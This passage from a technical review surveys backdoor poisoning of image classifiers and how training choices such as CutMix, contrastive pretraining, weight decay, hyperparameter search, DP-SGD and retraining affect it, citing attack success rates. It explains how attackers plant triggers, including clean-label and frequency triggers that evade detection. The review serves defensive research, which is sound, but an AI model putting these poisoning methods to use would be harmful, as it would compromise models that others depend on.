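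The distribution of mixing weights also differs. Truong and colleagues drew them uniformly, so half fell between 0.25 and 0.75. For their main CIFAR results, Verma and colleagues used a distribution that puts 69% of the weights in that range. With these settings, the error of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 fell from 4.83% to 2.95%, but in the backdoor experiment manifold mixup left accuracy unchanged. The variant used in that experiment may be weaker than the original, so its failure against the black square isn't good evidence about the full method.

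Manifold mixup could also make a backdoor harder to find after training. Verma and colleagues found that it flattens each class's hidden representations, so they vary in fewer directions. In small networks trained on MNIST, it roughly halved a measure of the variation outside the main direction, from 78.7 to 41.0. Blending the input images lowered this measure only to 66.9. If flattening mixes the poisoned images in with the real images of their assigned class, a defender who looks for a separate group within that class would be less likely to find one.

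### Contrastive pretraining as a defence

A different family of methods also goes by the name of contrastive learning, but it uses no labels. SimCLR, a well-known example, makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it in different ways. It trains the network to give the two copies similar representations and to keep them apart from those of other pictures. Following Li and colleagues, with $x^+$ for the second copy, $\mathcal{N}_x$ for the other pictures and $\tau$ for a temperature, the loss for one picture is

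$$-\log \frac{e^{\,h(x)^\top h(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,h(x)^\top h(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{x^- \in \mathcal{N}_x} e^{\,h(x)^\top h(x^-)/\tau}}$$

The pairwise contrastive loss that Truong and colleagues used groups images by label, so mislabelling a sunflower as a rose pulls its representation towards those of roses. SimCLR pairs each image only with the other copy of itself and never gives the network the labels, so a false label has no effect.

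Huang and colleagues turned this into a defence for developers who have to train on suspicious data and have no clean images of their own. It has three stages:

1. Remove all the labels and train the network with SimCLR or a similar method.
2. Freeze everything except the last layers, and train those on all the images with their labels. Keep the images with the lowest loss as trustworthy.
3. Remove the labels from the remaining images and fine-tune the whole network on both sets.

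After the first stage, the poisoned CIFAR-10 images lay close to images of their true class and no longer formed a group of their own. A sunflower with a square would be among the sunflowers, where the label "rose" looks like an ordinary labelling mistake and produces a high loss in the second stage. Huang and colleagues use a special loss in that stage that widens the gap between poisoned and clean images. The sorting doesn't need to be perfect, as long as few poisoned images end up in the trusted set.

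The paper gives two reasons why the trigger doesn't survive the first stage: without labels, nothing ties it to the target class, and SimCLR's strong image augmentations damage the pattern. In the paper's experiments, the defence reduced the backdoor threat while keeping accuracy on clean images high. The defence continues past the second stage because freezing most of the network lowers accuracy somewhat, and the poisoned images would still interfere with the last layers.

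The pairwise regularisers in Truong and colleagues' experiment depend on the labels that the attacker has falsified. Huang and colleagues learn the hidden representation without labels, which is a more fundamental change than adding a term to the loss. Their method requires a long additional training phase and control over the whole training process, so someone who only fine-tunes a downloaded network for a dozen epochs would have to rebuild much of the pipeline.

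### Contrastive pretraining as a target

An attacker can also poison training that uses no labels. The attacker chooses a trigger that survives the alterations and adds it only to images that really belong to the target class. Both copies of a picture then contain the trigger, and the network learns it as one of the features these pictures share. Li and colleagues tested such an attack on three methods, using a ResNet-18 and poisoning 1% of the images. The trigger was a change in the frequencies that make up the image. The figures are attack success rates.

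| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 61.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet100 (100 classes from ImageNet) | 42.4% | 45.1% | 48.1% |

For comparison, their two clean-label attacks on ordinary supervised training succeeded 67% and 32% of the time on CIFAR-10. The success rate on ImageNet100 may be lower because the networks learned that task poorly, with clean accuracy below 50%.

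These backdoors are also harder to find. In supervised training, the loss of the poisoned images usually dropped much faster than that of the clean ones, in some cases to almost zero within a few epochs. In contrastive training, both losses fell at about the same pace, and the poisoned images overlapped with clean images of the target class instead of forming a separate group. This leaves little signal for defences that rely on either difference.

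Huang and colleagues excluded attacks on label-free training from their study because, they argued, such attackers need to control more than the data. That is a reasonable description of some attacks, but not of the one Li and colleagues tested, in which the attacker only alters images. The three-stage defence therefore protects mainly against false labels and against triggers that cropping and similar changes destroy. It would be sensible to test it with a frequency trigger on correctly labelled images as well as with a black square.

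Attackers who only want to ruin the model don't need labels either. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes poisoned CIFAR-10 data that lowered the accuracy of contrastive learning to between 61% and 68%, and that of supervised learning to about 10%, the level of random guessing. Two older poisons designed for supervised learning left contrastive learning with accuracies of 82% and 91%. Again, a method that withstands attacks on supervised training can be vulnerable to an attack designed for that method.

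### Captions and downloaded encoders

OpenAI's CLIP and its successors apply contrastive training to pictures with captions, treating each picture and its caption as a matching pair. The caption acts as a label, and an attacker can falsify it, as in *ToxicTextCLIP*. Huang and colleagues' reason for trusting contrastive pretraining, that it never uses the labels, therefore doesn't apply to these models.

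Few developers train such a model themselves. Most download the encoder, which turns a picture into a hidden representation, and add a small classifier. Abbasi and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that a backdoor in a published encoder can survive fine-tuning and pass to classifiers built on it for different tasks. Truong and colleagues used regularisers to stop a network from learning a new trigger, which is a different task from making it forget one already in the downloaded weights.

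## Data augmentation, weight penalties and other training settings

Truong and colleagues' regularisers act on the hidden representation, but most developers regularise by altering the training images at random, penalising large weights or stopping training early. They do this to improve accuracy, but it also changes how much poisoned data an attacker needs. In published tests, CutMix, which mixes training images, gave good protection without reducing accuracy. However, those tests used small patches on correctly labelled images, and such attacks are probably easier to stop than a black square with a false label.

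### Mixing training images

Mixup blends two whole pictures and their labels in the same proportion, as manifold mixup does with hidden representations. CutMix cuts a box out of one picture and pastes it onto another. With $M$ for a mask that is 0 inside the box and 1 outside it, and $\gamma$ for a random number between 0 and 1, the new image and label are

$$x_{\text{mix}} = M \odot x + (1-M) \odot x', \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \gamma\, y + (1-\gamma)\, y'$$

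Each side of the box is $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ times the matching side of the image, so the box covers a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the image, or less if part of the box falls outside it.

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, 2020) tested both methods with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on either a tenth (500) or all 5,000 of the target class's training images. They then added the patch to test images from one other class and counted how many the model classified as the target class. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (*DP-InstaHide*, 2021) repeated the test with 20 runs per setting instead of four. The table gives attack success rates.

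| Training | 10% patched, 2020 | 10% patched, 2021 | All patched, 2020 | All patched, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 57% | 45.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Mixup | 42% | 23.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| CutMix | 23% | 7.0% | 36% | 14.1% |

Neither paper reports how much results varied between runs. With four runs and randomly chosen classes, the 15-point benefit of mixup in 2020 could be due to chance. The 2021 figures are more reliable, and CutMix does much better in both years.

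Clean accuracy was 94% to 95% in every case when a tenth of the target class was patched. With the whole class patched, it was still 94% with CutMix but fell to 85% with mixup or no mixing. With ten equal classes, a 9-point drop is equivalent to misclassifying nearly one whole class, so the networks without CutMix had probably learned to recognise the target class by its patch alone.

Both papers use clean-label poisoning, unlike Truong and colleagues' attack. The patch goes on images that already belong to the target class, and the attack formula changes their pixels but not their labels. (One sentence in the 2020 paper places the patch on the other class, but the caption of its results table and the 2021 appendix contradict this.) The attack is weak even without mixing. With 500 patched images it worked only about half the time, whereas 150 were enough for the ordinary patch attack in *BaDExpert*.

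In 2021, Borgnia and colleagues also tested mixup and CutMix against two more elaborate clean-label attacks. Mixup lowered the success of the hidden-trigger backdoor from 60% to 20%, and CutMix lowered it to 10%. For the other attack, mixup lowered success from 65% to 25%, and CutMix lowered it to 15%. Two established defences that filter out images with unusual hidden representations did far worse. When the plain patch was on a tenth of the class's images, they left success at 44% and 48% and lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

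### Why CutMix weakens a small trigger

Suppose a poisoned image shows a sunflower with a black square and is labelled "rose". CutMix pastes a box from it onto a picture of a tulip. The box contains the square and covers 30% of the picture. The square appears at full strength, but the new label is 30% "rose" and 70% "tulip". Mixup with the same label would show the square at 30% strength. This would keep the trigger and the "rose" label in proportion, so the network could learn the link between them as it would without mixing.

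CutMix can also remove the trigger but keep most of the poisoned label. If a patch from a tulip picture covers the square on the sunflower, the label may still be 70% "rose".

The link between square and label gets weaker, but it doesn't disappear. Let $s$ be the poisoned image's share of the mixed picture, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A small trigger survives with a probability of about $s$, so among the mixed pictures that contain it, the average share of "rose" from the poisoned image is

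$$\frac{\int_0^1 s \cdot s \, ds}{\int_0^1 s \, ds} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Among those that have lost it, the average is one third. "Rose" is still the best guess when the square is visible, and the attack succeeds as long as "rose" gets the highest score. The mismatch between trigger and label can therefore make a backdoor harder to learn, but it can't by itself explain a drop from 45.6% to 7%.

Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix also cuts the patch apart. This should contribute to the protection, since by a rough calculation a box covering 30% of a CIFAR-10 image cuts through the 4-pixel patch about 19% of the time and contains all of it about 16% of the time. The true labels probably help too, because CutMix supplies many correctly labelled pieces of truck without the patch. CutMix will probably protect less against poisoned images with false labels, because only the trigger predicts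 those labels. Someone should repeat the experiment with false labels.

CutMix should do less against triggers that cover the whole image, such as a sine wave, than against patches, though neither paper tested one. A box with 30% of the poisoned image contains 30% of the wave, at full contrast, and brings 30% of the label, so the shares of trigger and label match again. On an image 224 pixels wide, such a box is about 123 pixels wide and holds three full waves, which a network could well recognise. A box pasted over the poisoned image can't hide the wave completely unless it covers nearly the whole image.

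*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) is a more recent defence that uses mixup, and it is meant for training in which most images have no labels. Blurring the images and changing the loss reduced attack success from 90% to 1% before mixup was added. Mixup then helped to recover the clean accuracy lost in these steps, so the result is weak evidence about mixup as a defence on its own.

The best augmentation also depends on the attack. Borgnia and colleagues found that mixup lowered the success rate of a triggerless attack from 90% to 45%, while CutMix lowered it only to 75%, although CutMix worked better than mixup against patches. When the attacker took the augmentation into account, the rates were 72% with mixup and 60% with CutMix. Blending four images lowered the rate to 5%, or 55% when the attacker adapted, but reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 87.5%. The claim in the paper's title, protection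 without such a trade-off, holds only for the milder augmentations.

### Weight penalties and the backdoor learning curve

A weight penalty, also called weight decay, adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The network then uses large weights only where they reduce the error enough to be worth their cost. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, examined how such limits affect a backdoor. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, $w$ for the strength of the penalty and $\beta$ for the weight on the poisoned images, they train

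$$\theta^*(\beta) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \beta\, L_{\text{poisoned}}(\theta) + w \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \right]$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how much weight the poisoned images have in training, from 0 (none) to 1 (full weight). The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against $\beta$, treating the attacker's label as correct. If the curve drops early, the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned images have little weight.

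The slope at the start of the curve measures this speed. For convex models, whose loss has a single lowest value, it follows from

$$\left.\frac{dL_{\text{trigger}}}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0} = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trigger}}^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_{\text{poisoned}}$$

The last factor is how hard the poisoned images push on the weights. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes how strongly the rest of the loss resists that push. The penalty adds $2w$ to each diagonal entry of $H$, so a stronger penalty makes the weights move less. Cinà and colleagues convert the slope into a score, $-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(\text{slope})$, which is near 0 if the model hardly reacts to the poison and near 1 if it learns the backdoor very quickly. A developer can compute the score for a trigger they choose without retraining the model on poisoned data for each setting.

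**Convex models.** The researchers trained four kinds of simple classifier on pairs of classes, such as airplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training images per pair. For photographs, the classifiers worked on features from a pretrained AlexNet. With 10% of the data poisoned, there was a range of settings in which clean accuracy was high and the backdoor mostly failed. For the most flexible classifier, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, this range combined a strong penalty with a smooth boundary. (One sentence places the range for linear classifiers at weak regularisation, which contradicts the rest of the paper and is probably a slip.)

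The range shrank when the trigger was larger or more visible, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a linear classifier works directly on pixels and the trigger raises $k$ of them by an amount $a$. The cheapest way to shift the score by $\Delta$ is to spread the weight evenly over those pixels, which adds

$$w\,k\left(\frac{\Delta}{k a}\right)^2 = \frac{w\,\Delta^2}{k\,a^2}$$

to the penalty. Doubling the side of a square makes the backdoor four times cheaper. A pattern over all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit costs about as much at a tenth of full strength as a full-strength square of 3 by 3 pixels. A weight penalty therefore has the same gap as CutMix, because it should work best against small triggers.

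There is much less evidence for deep networks. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on Imagenette and varied the number of epochs, the network size and the amount of poison, but not the weight penalty. Their trigger was a pattern over the whole image, meant to make the network predict the class after the true one in the list, so the network had to recognise the object as well as the trigger.

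| Network | Epochs | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 15% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 42% | 88% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 53% | 89% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72% | 94% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 81% | 95% | 98.8% |

At 5% poisoning, training for 10 epochs instead of 50 lowered attack success by 9 to 11 points and accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points. At 15% poisoning, the shorter training barely changed attack success. None of these settings is close to the convex models' safe range.

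The slope scores look almost identical for all these networks because the arctangent compresses the differences between steep slopes. With 5% poisoned, the scores for the smallest step in $\beta$, from 0 to 0.01, were 0.9955 for ResNet-18 after 10 epochs and 0.9992 for ResNet-50 after 50, which correspond to slopes of about −140 and −800. The loss on triggered images therefore fell by about 1.4 and 8 when the poisoned images had a hundredth of their normal weight, compared with about 6.5 and 10 at full weight. For ResNet-50, nearly four fifths of the fall occurred at a hundredth of the weight, so reducing the influence of suspicious images would hardly help unless their weight were close to zero.

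However, the score predicts attack success poorly in these networks. For ResNet-18 after 10 epochs, attack success rose from 42% with 5% of the data poisoned to 88% with 15% poisoned, but the score was 0.9955 in both cases.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied how to choose the strength of the penalty under attacks that raise a model's overall error. They found it best to use a small trusted dataset, and the chosen penalty grew with the amount of poison. A backdoor hardly changes the error on trusted images, so choosing the penalty to minimise that error won't strengthen it in response to a backdoor. The validation data also have to include triggered images.

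### Searching for safer settings

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add such images to the search for training settings that many developers run anyway. The ordinary search looks for the highest clean accuracy. Theirs has a second objective, the lowest success rate for the easily learned noise patch that they use to measure the resistance point. A search tool that handles several objectives returns a list of compromises, from which the developer picks one. For tools that accept only one objective, they combine the two with a trade-off weight $v$:

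$$\max\; \big[\, v \cdot \text{clean accuracy} - (1-v) \cdot \text{attack success} \,\big], \qquad v = \frac{\Delta_{\text{attack}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} + \Delta_{\text{attack}}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of accuracy that the developer would accept in return for a reduction $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ in attack success. Someone who would give up 3 points of accuracy to reduce success by 100 points gets $v = 100/103 = 0.971$. (The paper prints 0.967.)

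The full procedure has four steps:

1. Search for accurate settings in the usual way, with 99 models.
2. Measure the resistance point of the best settings, with 27 models.
3. Poison the data at twice that rate and search again with both objectives, with 360 models.
4. Measure the resistance point of the new settings, with another 27.

The poison rate in the third step has to be high enough that some models learn the patch, since otherwise all settings look equally safe, but low enough that a setting can resist the patch without ruining the classifier. Training all 513 models in the four steps on one graphics card would take three to four days for CIFAR-10 and about two months for ImageNet, so the researchers stopped unpromising ImageNet runs early and used nine cards.

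| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 | 3.4 times |
| CelebA-Smile | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 | 3.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 | 5.3 times |
| ImageNet-1K | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 | 2.5 times |

The paper summarises this as a 3- to 5-fold increase. Each resistance point is a single estimate, so the smaller increase for ImageNet is the least certain. On CIFAR-10, the new settings also raised the resistance points for four other triggers by 2.7 to 3.7 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase there. For example, the resistance point rose from 97 to 294 poisoned images for a single-pixel backdoor, and from 9 to 33 for the clean-label attack Narcissus.

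With a limit on uploads per person, the attacker would need roughly three times as many accounts as before. Larger gains in resistance came with large losses in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising the resistance point about 9-fold lowered accuracy by 15 points, and raising it about 100-fold lowered accuracy by 42 points, which left a classifier that was wrong more than half the time.

**Which settings mattered.** The researchers estimated how much of the variation in the CIFAR-10 search each setting explained by itself. For resistance to the patch, momentum explained 7%, label noise (randomly changing some training labels) 6%, and batch size, learning rate and choice of optimiser 5% each. Gradient clipping explained 4%, gradient noise 3%, and the learning-rate schedule and weight decay 1% each. The choice of optimiser explained 36% of the variation in accuracy.

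The separate effects of the nine settings together explain only 37% of the variation in resistance. Much of the rest presumably comes from combinations of settings, such as a high learning rate with a large batch, so a developer can't expect to copy one safe value from the paper. The low figure for weight decay doesn't refute Cinà and colleagues, because the search stopped at a penalty of 0.001, which may have been too weak to block the backdoor.

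**Rare classes.** Settings that stop a network from learning a few poisoned images may also stop it from learning a few unusual but genuine ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this by removing 90% of the cat images from CIFAR-10, which left 500. The settings that resisted poisoning lowered accuracy on cats. Average accuracy can hide this loss, so the developer should check the smallest classes separately before accepting the new settings.

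In a small FashionMNIST experiment, the search also varied the network's design, including dropout and the size of the convolutional filters. The resistance point rose by a factor of 6.9 and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, compared with a factor of 3.4 and 2.2 points when the design stayed fixed. The result is promising, but it comes from one simple dataset and a very small network.

### Noisy, clipped gradients

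DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) directly limits the influence of each training image. It shortens any image's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights. The method comes from privacy research, where it is meant to prevent anyone from telling from a model whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Limiting the influence of each image also limits how much a few poisoned images can change the model.

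The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned images grows. The parameter $\varepsilon$ measures the strength of the protection, with smaller values being stricter. For the simplest form of the guarantee, Borgnia and colleagues quote a theorem that an attack with $l$ poisoned images must still fail at least $e^{-l\varepsilon}$ times as often as it would with none. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an attack that would fail 97% of the time with no poisoned images can succeed at most 38% of the time with 45 of them. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is still very strict, the limit rises to 99%, so the guarantee is practically useless.

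In practice, the protection can be stronger than the theorem guarantees, but it lowers accuracy. In 2020, Borgnia and colleagues tested a version of DP-SGD against the triggerless attack on CIFAR-10. A little noise lowered the attack's success from 90% to 77% and accuracy from 92.1% to 91.3%. Five times as much noise reduced success to 1%, but accuracy fell to 81.6%, and an attacker who adapted to the defence still succeeded 40% of the time. These results are only weak evidence about backdoors with a trigger. This version also clipped the gradient of a whole batch instead of each image, because the network's batch-normalisation layers combine information from different images. Clipping by batch limits the influence of a single poisoned image less tightly.

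Instead of adding noise to the gradients, *DP-InstaHide* blends $k$ images and adds random noise to the result. The paper proves that blending makes the privacy guarantee at least $k$ times stronger than noise alone. But with four images per blend and a noise scale of 16 out of 255 brightness steps, its formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 210 for 50,000 images, which is too large to guarantee any protection against poisoning. Any evidence of protection at that setting has to come from the experiments.

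### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent test of ordinary training settings comes from federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, 10 of them malicious. They varied the honest participants' settings and measured the highest success rate each of four attacks could reach.

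| Change for honest participants | Reduction in highest attack success |
|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4 to 52 points |
| Local epochs from 2 to 20 | 13 to 62 points |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 4 to 67 points (three attacks) |
| Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 | 6 to 27 points |

A learning rate of 0.2 already gave much better protection than 0.05 at similar accuracy, while the highest momentum lowered accuracy by up to 25 points. With the settings that Lachnit and Karame recommend, the backdoor from one strong attack still worked on more than half of triggered images after the attack stopped, but for up to 98.6% less time. These settings lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. They also found that the published version of this attack had cut the honest participants' learning rate just as the attack began. With a constant rate, the attack was much weaker.

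These results don't transfer directly to a developer who trains one model on one dataset. In federated learning, longer training by honest participants works against the attacker because their data are clean. In central training, every extra epoch repeats the poisoned images, and Cinà and colleagues found stronger backdoors with more epochs. The learning-rate result is more likely to transfer. Lachnit and Karame suggest that high rates help a model learn general patterns instead of memorising a few examples, which could also hold in central training.

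Batch size shows the same conflict. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) examined models that describe computer code in words, trained centrally with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Larger batches were safer here, with average attack success falling from over 80% with one example per batch to under 5% with 32. The paper attributes this to clean examples diluting the poisoned ones in the same batch. But with a fixed number of epochs, larger batches also mean fewer updates, and at 32 the output quality of one of the three models had collapsed, so some of the apparent protection may come from too little training. This evidence is not enough to choose a batch size for an image classifier without further testing.

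Theory from 2026 supports another familiar setting, which is to keep the pretrained layers frozen. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a very simple model with two classes and a single adjustable feature. Let $p$ be the poison rate and $\alpha$ the strength of the trigger. If the features are fixed, training on poisoned data tilts the classifier towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $p\alpha$. A triggered image lies a distance $\alpha$ further in that direction, so the total effect grows with $p\alpha^2$. If the model can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the effect grows with $p\alpha^4$. To keep the effect constant as the poison rate falls, the attacker needs

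$$\alpha \propto p^{-1/2} \ \text{ with fixed features}, \qquad \alpha \propto p^{-1/4} \ \text{ with learned features}$$

If the amount of poison is cut to a hundredth, the trigger must be 10 times as strong against fixed features but only about 3 times as strong against learned ones. Seddik and Seddik also trained neural networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. At every poison rate they tried, a weaker trigger could backdoor the networks that learned features.

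The theory assumes that fixed features do not respond to the trigger, but Abad and colleagues' experiments with frozen layers suggest that real pretrained features may already respond to a plain square.

### An order in which to try them

No published experiment compares all these settings on the same poisoned data, so the order below starts with the ones that are easiest to try. Before changing any settings, the developer should measure attack success with the current ones, using falsely labelled poison images and at least two triggers, a small square and a pattern that covers the whole image. The attack should succeed about half the time at the chosen poison rate, so that the success rate has room to rise or fall when a setting changes.

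1. **Turn on CutMix, along with random flips and crops.** This takes a few lines of code and usually keeps or improves accuracy. If it stops the square but not the image-wide pattern, the next steps should concentrate on the pattern.
2. **Shorten the training.** The developer can compare the saved versions of a single run and choose the earliest one with acceptable accuracy. The gain may be small, but the test costs almost nothing.
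3. **Freeze the pretrained layers if the weights come from a trusted source.** Where the final layer is all that remains to train, a stronger weight penalty is also worth trying, since the evidence for penalties comes from models of this kind.
4. **Add triggered images to the search for training settings.** The search should vary learning rate, batch size, momentum, optimiser and label noise together, because their combined effect matters more than any single value. A loss of 2 or 3 points of accuracy is a reasonable limit, and the smallest classes need a separate check.
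5. **Use DP-SGD only if privacy already requires it, or if a large loss of accuracy is acceptable.** The developer should test it against the actual triggers, since a privacy guarantee loose enough for useful accuracy will rarely rule out a backdoor with dozens of poisoned images.

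## Retraining on clean data

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to erase it by training the model further on images known to be clean. Truong and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a few epochs of this made backdoors ineffective without affecting accuracy. In later tests with 1% or less of the data poisoned, however, ordinary retraining often left the backdoor almost intact, and some backdoors that seemed to be gone came back after a little more training on poisoned images.

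### The 2020 results

Truong and colleagues retrained each model from their comparison of triggers and networks on the trusted data for a fixed number of epochs, then measured attack success and accuracy again. The trusted set was a quarter the size of the poisoned one, though it is reported as a fifth in the paper. Excluding validation images, it had about 645 photographs for Flowers and 7,600 for CIFAR-10. The number of epochs and the learning rate for this step are not reported in the paper.

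After retraining, attack success with the fixed square fell from 75% to 8% for ResNet-50 on Flowers and from 74% to 4% for the same network on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by at most 2 points in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset, network and trigger, and rose by 5 points in the other. The table gives attack success after retraining, in percent. The last row gives the estimated score of a clean model with the same accuracy.

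| Trigger | Flowers: ResNet-50 | Flowers: NasNet | Flowers: NasNet-Mobile | CIFAR-10: ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10: NasNet | CIFAR-10: NasNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed square | 8 | 18 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Random square | 9 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Sine wave | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Low-variance | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Expected from ordinary errors | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

NasNet-Mobile kept no measurable backdoor on Flowers, but NasNet clearly kept part of it. NasNet probably kept part of the backdoor on CIFAR-10 too, where its 8% or 9% is several times what ordinary errors would produce. This comparison is rough because Truong and colleagues measured no baseline.

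The 18% is also an average, apparently over five models. If four of them had dropped to the 3% baseline, the trigger would still have worked 78% of the time on the fifth.

In a separate experiment on transparency, retraining sometimes failed to remove the sine wave and the low-variance pattern when they were strong. At the highest setting, $\alpha = 1$, the pattern replaces the whole picture, so all triggered images are identical and attack success can only be 0% or 100%. Even 100% wouldn't prove that a backdoor had survived, because a clean model would also have to give that picture some label. Results at somewhat lower values are more meaningful. Retraining on ordinary photographs may hardly change the network's answer to pictures with such a strong pattern, because they look so different from photographs. People can easily see these triggers, and Truong and colleagues recommend searching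 the training data for them.

### Why retraining works, and why it can fail

In the original training, the backdoor lowered the loss on the attacker's images. The trusted set contains no such images, and the backdoor doesn't raise the loss on clean ones, so the retraining loss favours neither keeping nor removing it. Retraining may still break the backdoor by accident if the network uses the same weights for the trigger and for ordinary features, because fitting the trusted images changes those weights.

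The final layer is the easiest place to see this. Let $v$ be the change that the trigger makes to the hidden representation, so that $Wv$ is what it adds to the class scores. With learning rate $\eta$, predicted probabilities $p(x)$ and correct label $y(x)$, one step of training on clean images changes this effect by

$$\Delta(Wv) = -\eta \sum_x \big(p(x) - y(x)\big)\,\big(h(x)^\top v\big)$$

The first factor is close to zero if the network already classifies the trusted images correctly and confidently, and the second if clean images contain nothing that resembles the trigger. In either case, the trigger keeps its effect. Even when both factors are large, the sum may not move $Wv$ towards zero.

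Earlier layers can have a similar problem. In most of these networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. If it outputs zero for every clean image, its gradient is zero too, and retraining can't change it. The trigger-only neurons that Gu and colleagues found nearly meet this condition.

Pruning removes such neurons directly. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removed the least active neurons and then fine-tuned the rest. This usually eliminated the backdoor in attacks with a fixed target label. In an attack on traffic signs where any wrong answer counted as success, the success rate fell from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning. Attackers can also design backdoors to survive retraining, so results against ordinary attacks show the defender's best case.

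### Low poison rates

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested plain retraining on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They used 1,000 clean images to retrain either all layers or only the last. For three of the four attacks, both methods worked when at least 10% of the data was poisoned and failed at 5% or less. For the fourth, a clean-label attack, they still worked at 5%. The next table gives averages over the four attacks at poison rates of 1% and 0.5%.

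| Retraining | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 94.7% |
| Last layer only | 91% | 94.4% |
| All layers | 74% | 92.6% |
| All layers, after resetting the last one to random values | 53% | 93.6% |
| All but the last layer, after resetting and freezing the last one | 15% | 91.8% |

Retraining all layers works less well against a simple patch than it does on average. With 1% of the data poisoned, attack success was still 99.8% after retraining all layers, compared with 3% for the method in the last row.

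Min and colleagues explain the effect of the poison rate with plots of the hidden representations. Triggered images formed a separate group when 10% of the data was poisoned, but mixed with real images of the target class at 1%. If a sunflower with a black square has almost the same representation as a real rose, any final layer that recognises the rose will also label the sunflower "rose". Removing the backdoor then requires changing the earlier layers. Retraining with the final layer frozen at random weights forces them to change, because the old features no longer fit that layer.

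This costs accuracy, so Min and colleagues developed a milder version, feature shift tuning. All layers can change, the last one starts from random weights, and an extra term penalises similarity between its new weights $w$ and its old weights $w_{\text{old}}$:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p_y + \mu\,\langle w, w_{\text{old}}\rangle, \qquad \lVert w\rVert = \lVert w_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

Across 19 attack settings on CIFAR-10, ten epochs of feature shift tuning lowered attack success to 0.5% on average and reduced accuracy by 1 point. ANP, a pruning method, left attack success at 12% or less in 18 of the settings but at 98% in the other. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a pretrained transformer, feature shift tuning lowered attack success to 0.2%, but accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.7%.

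The failures at low poison rates seem to contradict the 2020 results, since Truong and colleagues poisoned only about 1% of CIFAR-10. The amount of trusted data could explain the difference, because they retrained on more than seven times as many images. Their backdoors were also weaker before retraining.

A further explanation is that their networks started from ImageNet weights. Zhu and colleagues plotted how two networks represented poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The poisoned images were fairly isolated in the pretrained network but mixed with clean images in the network trained from scratch. But pretraining alone doesn't make a backdoor easy to remove. In the pretrained transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, two more elaborate kinds of fine-tuning left average attack success rates of 58% and 45%, while resetting the last layer and retraining the whole network left 2%. Repeating the 2020 experiment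 with only 1,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images would show how much the amount of data matters.

For the choice of settings, the evidence favours changing the network as much as accuracy allows:

- **Learning rate.** A very low rate leaves the weights close to the backdoored ones. Min and colleagues tried 0.01 to 0.03 for all layers, and the higher rates worked slightly better against a blended trigger but cost too much accuracy. These values are for their optimiser and network, so a developer should raise the rate until accuracy on trusted validation images starts to suffer.
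- **Epochs.** Extra epochs can't fully make up for a poor method. Once the network fits the trusted images, the factor $p(x) - y(x)$ is near zero and the weights hardly move.
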